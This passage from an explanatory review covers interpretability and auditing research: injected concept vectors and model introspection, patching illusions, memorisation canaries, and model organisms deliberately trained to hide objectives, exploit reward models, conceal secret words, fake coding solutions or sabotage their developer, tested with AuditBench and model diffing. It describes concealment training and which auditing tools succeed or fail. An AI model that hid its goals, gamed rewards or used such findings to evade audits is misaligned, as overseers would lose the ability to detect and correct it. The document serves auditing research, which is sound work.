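The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when the vector was added at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. A report of an injection was therefore at least about seven times as likely when there was one than when there was none, or about 8 decibans on Turing's scale.

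Lindsey ran several controls:

- To check for a general bias towards "yes", Lindsey added the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The models didn't say yes more often.
- A model steered towards bread might report an injection only to have a reason to mention bread. A different prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still reported injections on 18 percent of 50 trials.
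- Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 succeeded in noticing them on only 9 of 100 trials.

In another test, Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Normally the model said no. When Lindsey added the bread vector to the activations before that answer, the model more often said yes and made up a reason. Adding the vector only after the answer didn't have a similar effect, so the model was apparently checking its answer against earlier activations.

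### Replications on open models

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main test with 821 concepts on two large open models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for six models that accept images and gave each a blank grey picture. Only one of the six, Gemma-3-27B, reliably named the concepts. The table gives the best rates from these studies and Lindsey's.

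| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45% | 35% | 3 of 972 |

The figures for Qwen and Llama leave out garbled replies, and Qwen's two rates come from different layers.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that the ability to detect injections comes from the later stages of training. A version of Gemma-3-27B without those stages reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. Some of the later training also seems to hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, correct detection rose from 11 to 64 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 percent. They suggest that models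 learn to deny having thoughts.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the injected vector before asking the question, so that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could rely only on traces left in its earlier activations. The probability of "yes" after an injection was 0.3 percent. It rose to 39.9 percent when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such traces, and the false-alarm rate was 0.8 percent. A similar document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, so results with one prompt are weak evidence of what a model can do with another.

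### Other explanations for a correct report

In a small model, a bias towards "yes" can explain why the model appears to detect an injected thought. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that a strong injection in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised the logit for "yes", relative to "no", by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought and by 3.22 when they asked factual questions whose answer was no. But the same model could identify which of ten sentences had received the vector with up to 88 percent accuracy, which a general bias towards "yes" can't explain.

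Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave three models a similar task with the extra option of answering "none". The models picked the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, though only for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. They also named a position on 11 to 37 percent of trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues used activation patching to identify one small group of attention heads that affects whether a model reports a position, and another that helps select which position it reports.

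Unrelated factual questions may be too easy a control for larger models. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether a researcher had injected thoughts into a different model. At many layers, it said yes as often as when asked about itself. At one layer where the two rates differed, it still claimed in 29 percent of replies to feel as though it had hands. At the best layers, reports of injected thoughts were more common than any of these false claims, so some of the effect remained.

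Naming the concept is weaker evidence than detecting the injection, because adding a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues checked this by giving Gemma-3-27B the same injections under two prompts. It gave the exact concept word 31 percent of the time when asked about injected thoughts, and 3 percent when asked for the first word that came to mind. But in Qwen3-235B, three-quarters of the wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that their models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that the correct names come from steering. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could partly recover which of nine concepts they had injected, even after removing the vector. Lederman and Mahowald object that the earlier steering could still have made the concept's name more likely.

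Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested what kind of anomaly the models detect. They added a third kind of trial, in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as injections. The models also failed to distinguish the altered prompts from injections when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything irregular, without special access to their own activations. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspection, as long as the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. Both sides accept that the injection causes the reports, and they disagree mostly about what should count as introspection.

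Models can also attribute an inserted concept to the wrong source. In 23 percent of trials, Gemma-3-27B reported seeing the injected object in a blank picture. When the picture showed another object, its rate of correctly reporting the injected concept as a thought fell from 35 to 3 percent.

Training may make such reports more reliable. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that ordinary training led models to base their reports on signals that merely correlated with the internal value they were reporting. Training them on values that the researchers had altered made the reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

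### Activations that no text would produce

An inserted vector can push an activation outside its normal range. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that a wide range of intervention methods can do this, and they mention patching experiments that multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15. The output may then show only how the network responds to abnormal activations, much as a forged telegram full of impossible code groups would show only how clerks handle garbled messages.

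One check measures how far the altered activation a lies from the average μ of normal ones, allowing for how much they vary in each direction:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Σ is a table of the variances and correlations of normal activations. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patch if D exceeds 2, and classes it as harmful if it also changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. But in 1,000 dimensions, a typical draw from a bell curve has a D of about √1000, or 32, so a cut-off of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the program rescaled D. The output test doesn't separate real effects from spurious ones either, since it classes any flagged patch with a large effect as harmful.

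A common alternative is to compare the concept vector with a random vector of the same length, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that equally long vectors can do unequal damage. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a more direct comparison. Pushing activations at two neighbouring positions about equally far from normal had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence. Damage alone would probably have had an effect at both positions.

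Grant and colleagues proposed a training penalty that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the penalty reduces overall divergence from natural activations but doesn't target the harmful part of that divergence.

### An effect through an unused pathway

A patch can also produce exactly the expected output without revealing how the network normally works. Researchers often patch only one direction v of an activation, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. If a is the original activation and a′ the one from the other run, the patched activation is

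a + (v·(a′ − a))v

Makelov and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a network that returns its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

For an input of 1 the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along v = (0.707, 0.707, 0), which points halfway between the first two units, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have found where the network stores its input, but it changed only the first two units, which play no part in the normal computation, and the difference in the first switched on the second.

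They found the same effect in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then describe one of them giving something to someone. The model should finish with the other person's name. They patched in activations from the same sentence with the first two names swapped. The table shows how much this reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong one, where 100 percent would be a tie.

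| Where they patched | Whole activation | Learned direction | Direction without its unread part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 47% | 14% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 124% | 141% | 128% |

The last column shows the results of their proposed check, which removes the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, like the first unit in the small network. In the MLP, this removed most of the effect. In the residual stream, nearly all of the effect remained, and other tests supported the view that the direction there carries the order of the names.

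Makelov and colleagues argue that such illusions should be common, which Wu and others dispute. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small example are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating its hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the one the network uses. They argue that the same isn't true of GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

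Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of patching along every learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. They prove that the effects of directions at right angles approximately add up to the effect of patching everything. In the small network, the sum is exact. Patching along (0.707, 0.707, 0) changes the output by +4, along (0.707, −0.707, 0) by −4, and along the third unit by +4. These add up to 4, which is also the effect of changing the input from 1 to 5. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation changes the output in the opposite direction.

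A common method for finding directions encourages this. It trains a direction so that patching it makes the other run's answer as likely as possible, which rewards ever larger effects. On a film-review task, one such direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of replacing the whole prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match that effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

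Their comparison would have exposed the direction in GPT-2's MLP as an illusion, because patching the whole activation there did nothing useful. It wouldn't expose the one in the small network, where the direction and the whole activation both change the output by 4. A direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation also isn't necessarily an illusion, since the residual-stream direction had a larger effect too.

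### The model's own use of the code

In all these experiments, researchers know which numbers they inserted and where, but they must still infer that the model uses the same numbers for the same concept when nobody interferes. Before the Battle of Midway, American analysts could have copied AF from genuine Japanese traffic into a forged message. They would have known that the message contained AF, and a Japanese reaction would have shown that AF meant something to its readers. But only a message the Japanese wrote themselves showed that they used AF for Midway.

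Lindsey looked for a similar pattern without injection by asking models to copy out a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The activations were more similar to the aquarium vector than to vectors for other words, and this similarity was greater than when the prompt said not to think about aquariums. The models therefore produce something like the inserted pattern themselves. This doesn't show that later layers use it to represent aquariums, and in some models, including Opus 4.1, the similarity fell back to its usual level by the final layer.

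## Planting behaviours through training data

Training data can plant something lasting in a model because training changes the model's weights, whereas adding a vector to the activations has an effect only while the researcher keeps adding it. Researchers have planted random numbers, false facts, secret words and hidden goals this way, and then tested whether their tools could find them.

### Canaries

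A canary is an invented secret that a researcher adds to a model's training data to find out whether the model memorises it. Suppose the researcher picks six random digits and adds the sentence "The access code is 483920". After training, a program completes the sentence with each of the million possible codes, calculates how probable the model makes each version, and ranks them from most to least probable. The canary's exposure is

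exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code)

With a million candidates, the first term is 19.9, so the true code has an exposure of 19.9, the highest possible, if it ranks first. Its exposure falls to 10.0 if it ranks 1,000th and to 1 if it ranks 500,000th, which is roughly the rank expected by chance.

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues derived this formula from the number of guesses a thief would need to find a code. Without the model, finding one code among a million takes about half a million guesses on average. A thief who tries the codes in the model's order needs only as many guesses as the code's rank. Dividing the first number by the second and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the exposure minus one, and the researchers dropped the one for simplicity. If the model never saw the code, the chance of an exposure of 10 or more is about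 one in a thousand.

Their networks were tiny by today's standards. They added one social security number to five megabytes of financial news, and a network with about 600,000 parameters trained on that text could complete the number from its first three digits. In another test, a nine-digit canary ranked first among a billion candidates, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked candidate, which differed by one digit. Yet always picking the model's most likely next digit would have produced the wrong first digit. A high exposure therefore doesn't mean that the model will output the secret unprompted.

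Developers still use canaries, for instance in Google's tests of its PaLM 2 model, but recent work shows how much the results depend on the canaries themselves. At OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, trained models to rewrite rough emails and end them with a four-digit code, which made the highest possible exposure 13.3. Besides the number of repetitions, three things mattered:

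- Whether the rough email contained the code. If it did, the model could copy the code and hardly memorised it, even after many repetitions. If the researchers blanked it out, so that the model had to supply it, memorisation was much stronger.
- When the canary appeared. A canary that appeared a few times near the end of training could leave a stronger signal than one that appeared far more often but earlier.
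- Which other canaries were in the data. In Qwen3-1.7B, canaries that appeared only twice had an exposure well above chance when other canaries appeared up to 64 times. When every canary appeared twice, exposure fell to the level of chance.

How much a model leaks also depends on the kind of secret planted. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) put canaries into the data for pretraining, the long first stage of training, and found that secrets made of rare tokens leaked most. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) compares several canary designs, including random tokens and real emails. Low exposure for one kind of canary is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised other private details in its training data.

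### Showing a behaviour or describing it

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have some behaviour. The term comes from biology, where it refers to animals such as mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Researchers usually implant the behaviour with example conversations or documents about it.

Researchers make example conversations by instructing a capable model to behave in the chosen way and recording its replies. They then train the target model on those replies without the instruction, so that it learns to behave that way by default. For each behaviour, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 such conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones, which kept the model's behaviour normal the rest of the time.

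The other method is synthetic document finetuning, which can also implant false facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F:

1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the false fact is true, including supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for each type, and finally wrote and revised the documents.
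3. They trained the target model to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The ordinary pages, along with a tag at the start of each synthetic document, stopped the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations.

Researchers implant a behaviour by training a model on documents about that model. The AuditBench documents report invented evaluations in which a fictional assistant, "PRISM-4", is found to have the behaviour. After training, the target model shows the behaviour when its prompt identifies it as PRISM-4. The documents don't have to include examples of the behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents which only discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring could make a model do so either more often or less often.

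Either method can change more than researchers intend. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on answers to questions further from politics, but still changed the results of a test for gender bias.

### Checking that the behaviour took hold

A known-answer test is only as reliable as its answer key. If training failed to implant a behaviour, a tool that finds no sign of it is right, but the researchers will count the result as a failure.

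Slocum and colleagues test implanted facts in three ways. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They test whether the model still holds to the fact when warned that its training included something false, or when debating another model. They also use probes to compare the activations for implanted facts with those for true statements.

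Training on synthetic documents was the most effective way to implant a false fact. Putting the fact in the prompt also affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. Editing the weights directly, one short claim at a time, worked poorly throughout. Even training on documents was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents describing an inverse cube law of gravity used this law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage.

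A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted facts as true. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, identified all but the most plausible falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues point out that the second result doesn't prove disbelief. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected a trace of this difference.

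The AuditBench researchers tested each of their models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. Every model based on Llama 3.3 70B, which they used for their main results, showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to trigger prompts, and the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its lead over the original Qwen had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 models met both criteria.

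### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden problem, and others who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025 and describe it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores replies by predicting how much people would like them. These scores can be biased, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the biases. Marks and colleagues gave their model the hidden objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to hide its objective. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it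 had learned the general objective and not only the specific behaviours.

Four teams investigated the model. According to *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by the software company Maxim AI, three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), searches of the training data, and conversations designed to make the model reveal the objective.

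Because the winning teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which of the two led to their success. The data included documents that described the biases in plain English, so a team that found them had done something closer to capturing a codebook than to breaking a code. Developers can search their own training data, so this is a realistic way to audit a model, but its success is little evidence of how well anyone can read activations.

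People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same game to AI agents. A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When another program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. SAEs and searches of the training data were again crucial. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, which may have inflated their scores.

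The objective is harder to extract from a later copy of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. Marks and colleagues had found that their model revealed something about the biases in 1.2 percent of messages when it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4 percent of continuations when it continued a text about "the assistant". In the replication, both figures fell almost to zero after concealment training.

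### Models that keep a secret word

A secret word is easier to score than a hidden objective, for which a judge has to decide whether a description is close enough. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo, each giving hints about one secret word without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

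One tool they tried, the logit lens, applies the model's final step, which scores possible next tokens, to the activations of an earlier layer. This can reveal a word the model represents but doesn't write. The table shows how often each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
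| Starting the model's reply with "My secret word is" | 15% |
| The same, after three rounds of the game | 70% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| SAE, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

Playing the game was the most successful method. The methods that read activations look better with five guesses per attempt, but that gives them up to 50 chances to name the word instead of 10. *Pando* (2026) describes the general problem that if prompting can recover a planted secret, it is hard to tell how much an interpretability tool has contributed.

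In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added models with other kinds of secret. One, for example, gave advice that made sense only if the user was a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers first checked that each model had learned its secret. When they asked a Taboo model to give hints about a word of its choice, it consistently hinted at its secret word.

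A smaller language model then guessed the secrets, with and without help from each tool. When the trained models answered ordinary questions, information from their activations made the guesses more accurate in most cases. The same kind of information from the original models, before this training, gave almost no help, so the tools were detecting something that training had added.

When the auditors asked about the secret directly, starting the model's reply for it succeeded over 90 percent of the time with two of the three kinds of model. Reading activations helped less, and almost nothing worked on the Taboo models. A model can refuse to reveal a word without representing it, so the word may not be in its activations. An auditor who wants to read a secret from activations should therefore give the model a task that requires the secret.

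### AuditBench

AuditBench turns the auditing game into a standard test with 56 models. It covers 14 behaviours, including flattering users, faking solutions to programming problems that have none, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, four models learned it from either conversations or documents, then received either weaker or stronger training against admitting it.

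The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model and write the target's system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent lists ten possible behaviours, and another model decides whether any of them is correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target model and configuration, or 11,648 times in all.

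Three of the tools change how the agent samples text from the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's message. With text completion, the target continues text that isn't laid out as a conversation. Each tool has an assisted version, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
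|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Assisted text completion leads almost entirely because of its results on models trained on documents, where it succeeded in about 85 percent of runs. Its overall average of 58 percent implies a success rate of only about 31 percent on models trained on conversations. The document-trained models were trained to continue plain text, so the tool may succeed partly by getting them to repeat their training material.

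Five tools use the target's activations: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles, and two kinds of steering. They helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had weaker training against admitting the behaviour. There they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made little difference on the models trained on conversations that also had the weaker training, and they lowered the rate by nearly 4 points on the models with stronger training. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Much of the loss comes from steering towards honesty. Judging from the figures, the other four tools raised the success rate by about 3 points on average.

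The results behind these averages varied widely between behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific laws. On one of the easier versions of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with the SAE, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with assisted prefilling or text completion. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that used activations helped the agent find this behaviour. With assisted user sampling, the model wrote user messages in which the user said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training.

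*Introspection Adapters* (2026) has since reported higher success rates than any of these tools by training models to describe the behaviours they have learned.

### From a good clue to a right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. They gave a language model a tool's output and the true behaviour, and asked whether the output would point an investigator in the right direction. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

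In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never tried it. Steering models towards honesty sometimes misled the agent, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating those false leads.

In other cases the agent had the evidence but missed its meaning. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE found a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests. A judge who knows the behaviour sees the connection at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model was faking its solutions. Scoring a tool's output against a known answer therefore overestimates how useful the tool is to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

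### Why training is not like gardening

Gardening, the British minelaying trick, changed what the Germans wrote but not how they encrypted it, so a cipher setting that decrypted the planted words also decrypted the day's other messages.

Training changes the network itself. AuditBench kept Llama's original weights W fixed and trained a set of changes Δ to add to them, so the finished model has weights W + Δ. The planted behaviour would not exist without Δ. The researchers know about it because they planted it, but in a real audit they would want to know what W already contains. Codebreakers would be in a similar position if they slipped a page of their own into the enemy's codebook. They could test whether a method recovers that page, but reading it wouldn't tell them what any code group on the other pages means.

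The replication of the 2025 auditing game suggests that studying a planted behaviour only partly reveals what the features it uses mean in the original model, even if Δ works through features already in W. Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE trained on ordinary Llama and found a latent that became active when the altered model exploited a bias. In ordinary Llama, the same latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, though also to text about machine learning. A researcher who labelled it "exploiting reward models" from its activity in the altered model would have been wrong about the original.

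Even canaries have this problem, although developers can plant them in the model they will deploy. Learning that the model memorised 483920 doesn't reveal any other number it memorised. Canaries can also disturb what they are meant to measure. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that adding some canaries changed the exposure of others.

Some researchers train a model to learn about that same model. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses synthetic documents to find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. According to the paper, a false alarm would most likely occur because the training created the tendency instead of revealing it. The researchers therefore gave the same documents to a model that they didn't expect to be pretending. They also tested the suspected model for unrelated kinds of misbehaviour and found no general increase. This method comes closest to gardening,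 but training can alter the model being studied, so it requires checks that the British didn't need when they laid mines to help break Enigma.

Planted behaviours are more reliable for measuring how well an audit works. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company openly and included two harmless ones for comparison. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, while the agent alone caught only one saboteur. With just two harmless models, however, the test provides little evidence about false alarms, because an audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

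## Whether results on planted cases carry over to other models

Tests such as AuditBench measure how often tools find behaviours that researchers planted, but an auditor needs to know how often the same tools would find one that nobody planted. Much of the evidence comes from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, which resembles a procedure that gave Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, some of its best cribs.

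### The same message in two ciphers

The Germans sometimes sent the same message in two ciphers, one of which codebreakers could already read. The codebreakers decrypted that copy and used the text as a crib against the other. They called such a pair a kiss. *The 1944 Bletchley Park Cryptographic Dictionary*, reproduced on the website Codes and Ciphers, defines a kiss more narrowly, as a coincidence in the time of origin of two messages, which suggests that one may repeat the other. Under "re-encodement", the dictionary lists further signs of a repeat, such as similar length, familiar call signs and contents worth sending again.

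Erskine explains in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* why repeats mattered so much against the German navy. Naval Enigma had 336 possible wheel orders instead of the army's 60, and at first the codebreakers had almost no cribs for it. But some naval units had no Enigma machine, so the Germans sent certain messages both on Enigma and in a simpler hand cipher. For example, after sweeping mines that the Royal Air Force had laid, they often announced the reopened channel on Enigma and in a dockyard cipher that the British could read. When both signals had the same text, the codebreakers knew the exact wording of the Enigma message and didn't have to guess it.

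Weather reports were the other main source of cribs. U-boats shortened their reports with a codebook before enciphering them on Enigma, and the German weather service then broadcast the reports in a cipher that the British had broken. With a captured copy of the codebook, the codebreakers could reconstruct exactly what each U-boat had typed. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats changed to a new machine, a separate cipher and a new edition of the codebook. The cribs disappeared, and the codebreakers couldn't read the U-boats' signals again until December, after British sailors had recovered the new edition from a sinking submarine.

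### A model before and after training

Model diffing compares the internals of two related models, usually one before and one after further training. In its simplest form, researchers run the same text through both and subtract the activations at the same layer and position:

δ = h(after) − h(before)

Taking the difference δ cancels whatever the two models represent in the same way. If training added an unwanted behaviour, δ may show it without the thousands of unrelated features in an ordinary activation.

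This report, not the researchers, draws the parallel with kisses, because both methods pass one text through two systems. A kiss gave codebreakers plaintext because they could read one of the two ciphers, but nobody can fully read the original model's activations. Comparing the models is more like having one message encoded with two unsolved editions of a codebook, where the analyst can see which code groups changed but not what any of them mean. Researchers still have to interpret δ, though the model's later layers can help by turning vectors into words.

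The ideal reference for a model organism is the same model just before researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery* that many of the most advanced models have no natural equivalent of this reference. A commercial chatbot goes through several stages of training, and an unwanted behaviour could have come from any of them. If the auditor subtracts a very early version, δ also contains everything the model learned about being a chatbot. If the auditor subtracts a version that already had the behaviour, the subtraction removes the behaviour too.

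*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a partial solution to the problem. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE, trained on two models together to find features that only one of them has. This version works on models with different architectures, so an auditor could use an unrelated model as the reference. The researchers present it as a first step for finding unexpected differences, which other methods must then confirm. A fault that both models share also won't show up as a difference.

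### Five tokens of unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much a good reference can reveal. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through the original model and the model organism, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract one model's activations from the other's and average over the passages, which gives one average difference for each of the five positions.
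3. Decode each average into words. The logit lens is one way to do this. Another, Patchscope, puts the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat tokens, and records which token the model produces.
4. Steer the model organism by adding the average difference while it answers ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The passages had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, and averaging removes most of what is specific to each passage. Even so, at the best position for each model, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training. The tokens for a model with false beliefs about baking included "Culinary" and "masterful". Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and its tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, it responded to the request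 for a joke by talking about a cozy cat coffee.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also made them misbehave on other subjects. Another six were trained to play Taboo with a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model.

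An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify the subject of each model's training. It saw the decoded tokens and 20 pairs of steered and ordinary replies, and could send a few prompts to the original model and the model organism. Agents without the activation differences saw only ordinary replies, but could send up to 50 prompts. Another language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts, a description that named the subject earned a 2, and higher grades required particular facts.

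| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Prompting alone, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agents that relied on prompting could also question the original model, so lack of a reference doesn't explain why they lost. They did very well on the Taboo models, whose outputs openly reveal that they are playing the game. On most of the others, five tokens of irrelevant text revealed more than 50 well-chosen questions did.

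### Why this success was a warning

Minder and colleagues concluded from these results that the model organisms might be poor test cases. If the subject of training can be read from the model at the start of any text, the model must be representing that subject nearly all the time. This would do little to improve its predictions unless every training document was about the same thing. When all 40,000 documents are about cakes, cakes are always relevant, so a model that constantly represents them will predict the documents slightly better.

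To test this explanation, they patched the original model's activations into the trained model only along the direction of the average difference. If the constant signal is a form of overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting the training documents and better at predicting ordinary web text. Both happened in a Qwen model and a Llama model. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions of the training documents got much worse, but predictions of ordinary text also got slightly worse. Patching along control directions worsened predictions of ordinary text about as much, so the test couldn't isolate the effect there.

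Ordinary training seems to leave much weaker traces. When Minder and colleagues applied the method to broad chat training, they found little or nothing. Models adapted to one field of work fell between the chat models and the planted cases. The researchers also compared some of the organisms trained on false facts with versions from before chat training, so the difference included everything chat training had changed. The agent still did about as well. Forty thousand documents on a single subject had left a stronger trace than the much broader training that turned the model into a chatbot.

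Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, had already warned about this. Slocum had wanted to test auditing methods on models with planted false facts, but the models brought up the facts in only loosely related situations, which made the audit too easy. Cloud and Slocum add that narrow training, unlike ordinary training, doesn't constrain how the model behaves on other subjects, so odd behaviour can appear there, and that what the model learns may be more fragile than what it learns in ordinary training.

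Some model organisms even repeat material from their training data. *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026), a research note from a team at Arcadia Alignment, examined AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B that had learned their behaviours from synthetic documents. The team collected 18,584 completions without the system prompt that identifies the model as the fictional PRISM-4. About 15 percent mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, another name invented for the documents. In a sample of 300 of these, 41 percent were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of the unrelated ones also stated the hidden behaviour as fact. An AuditBench researcher replied that the benchmark's main results came from its Llama models.

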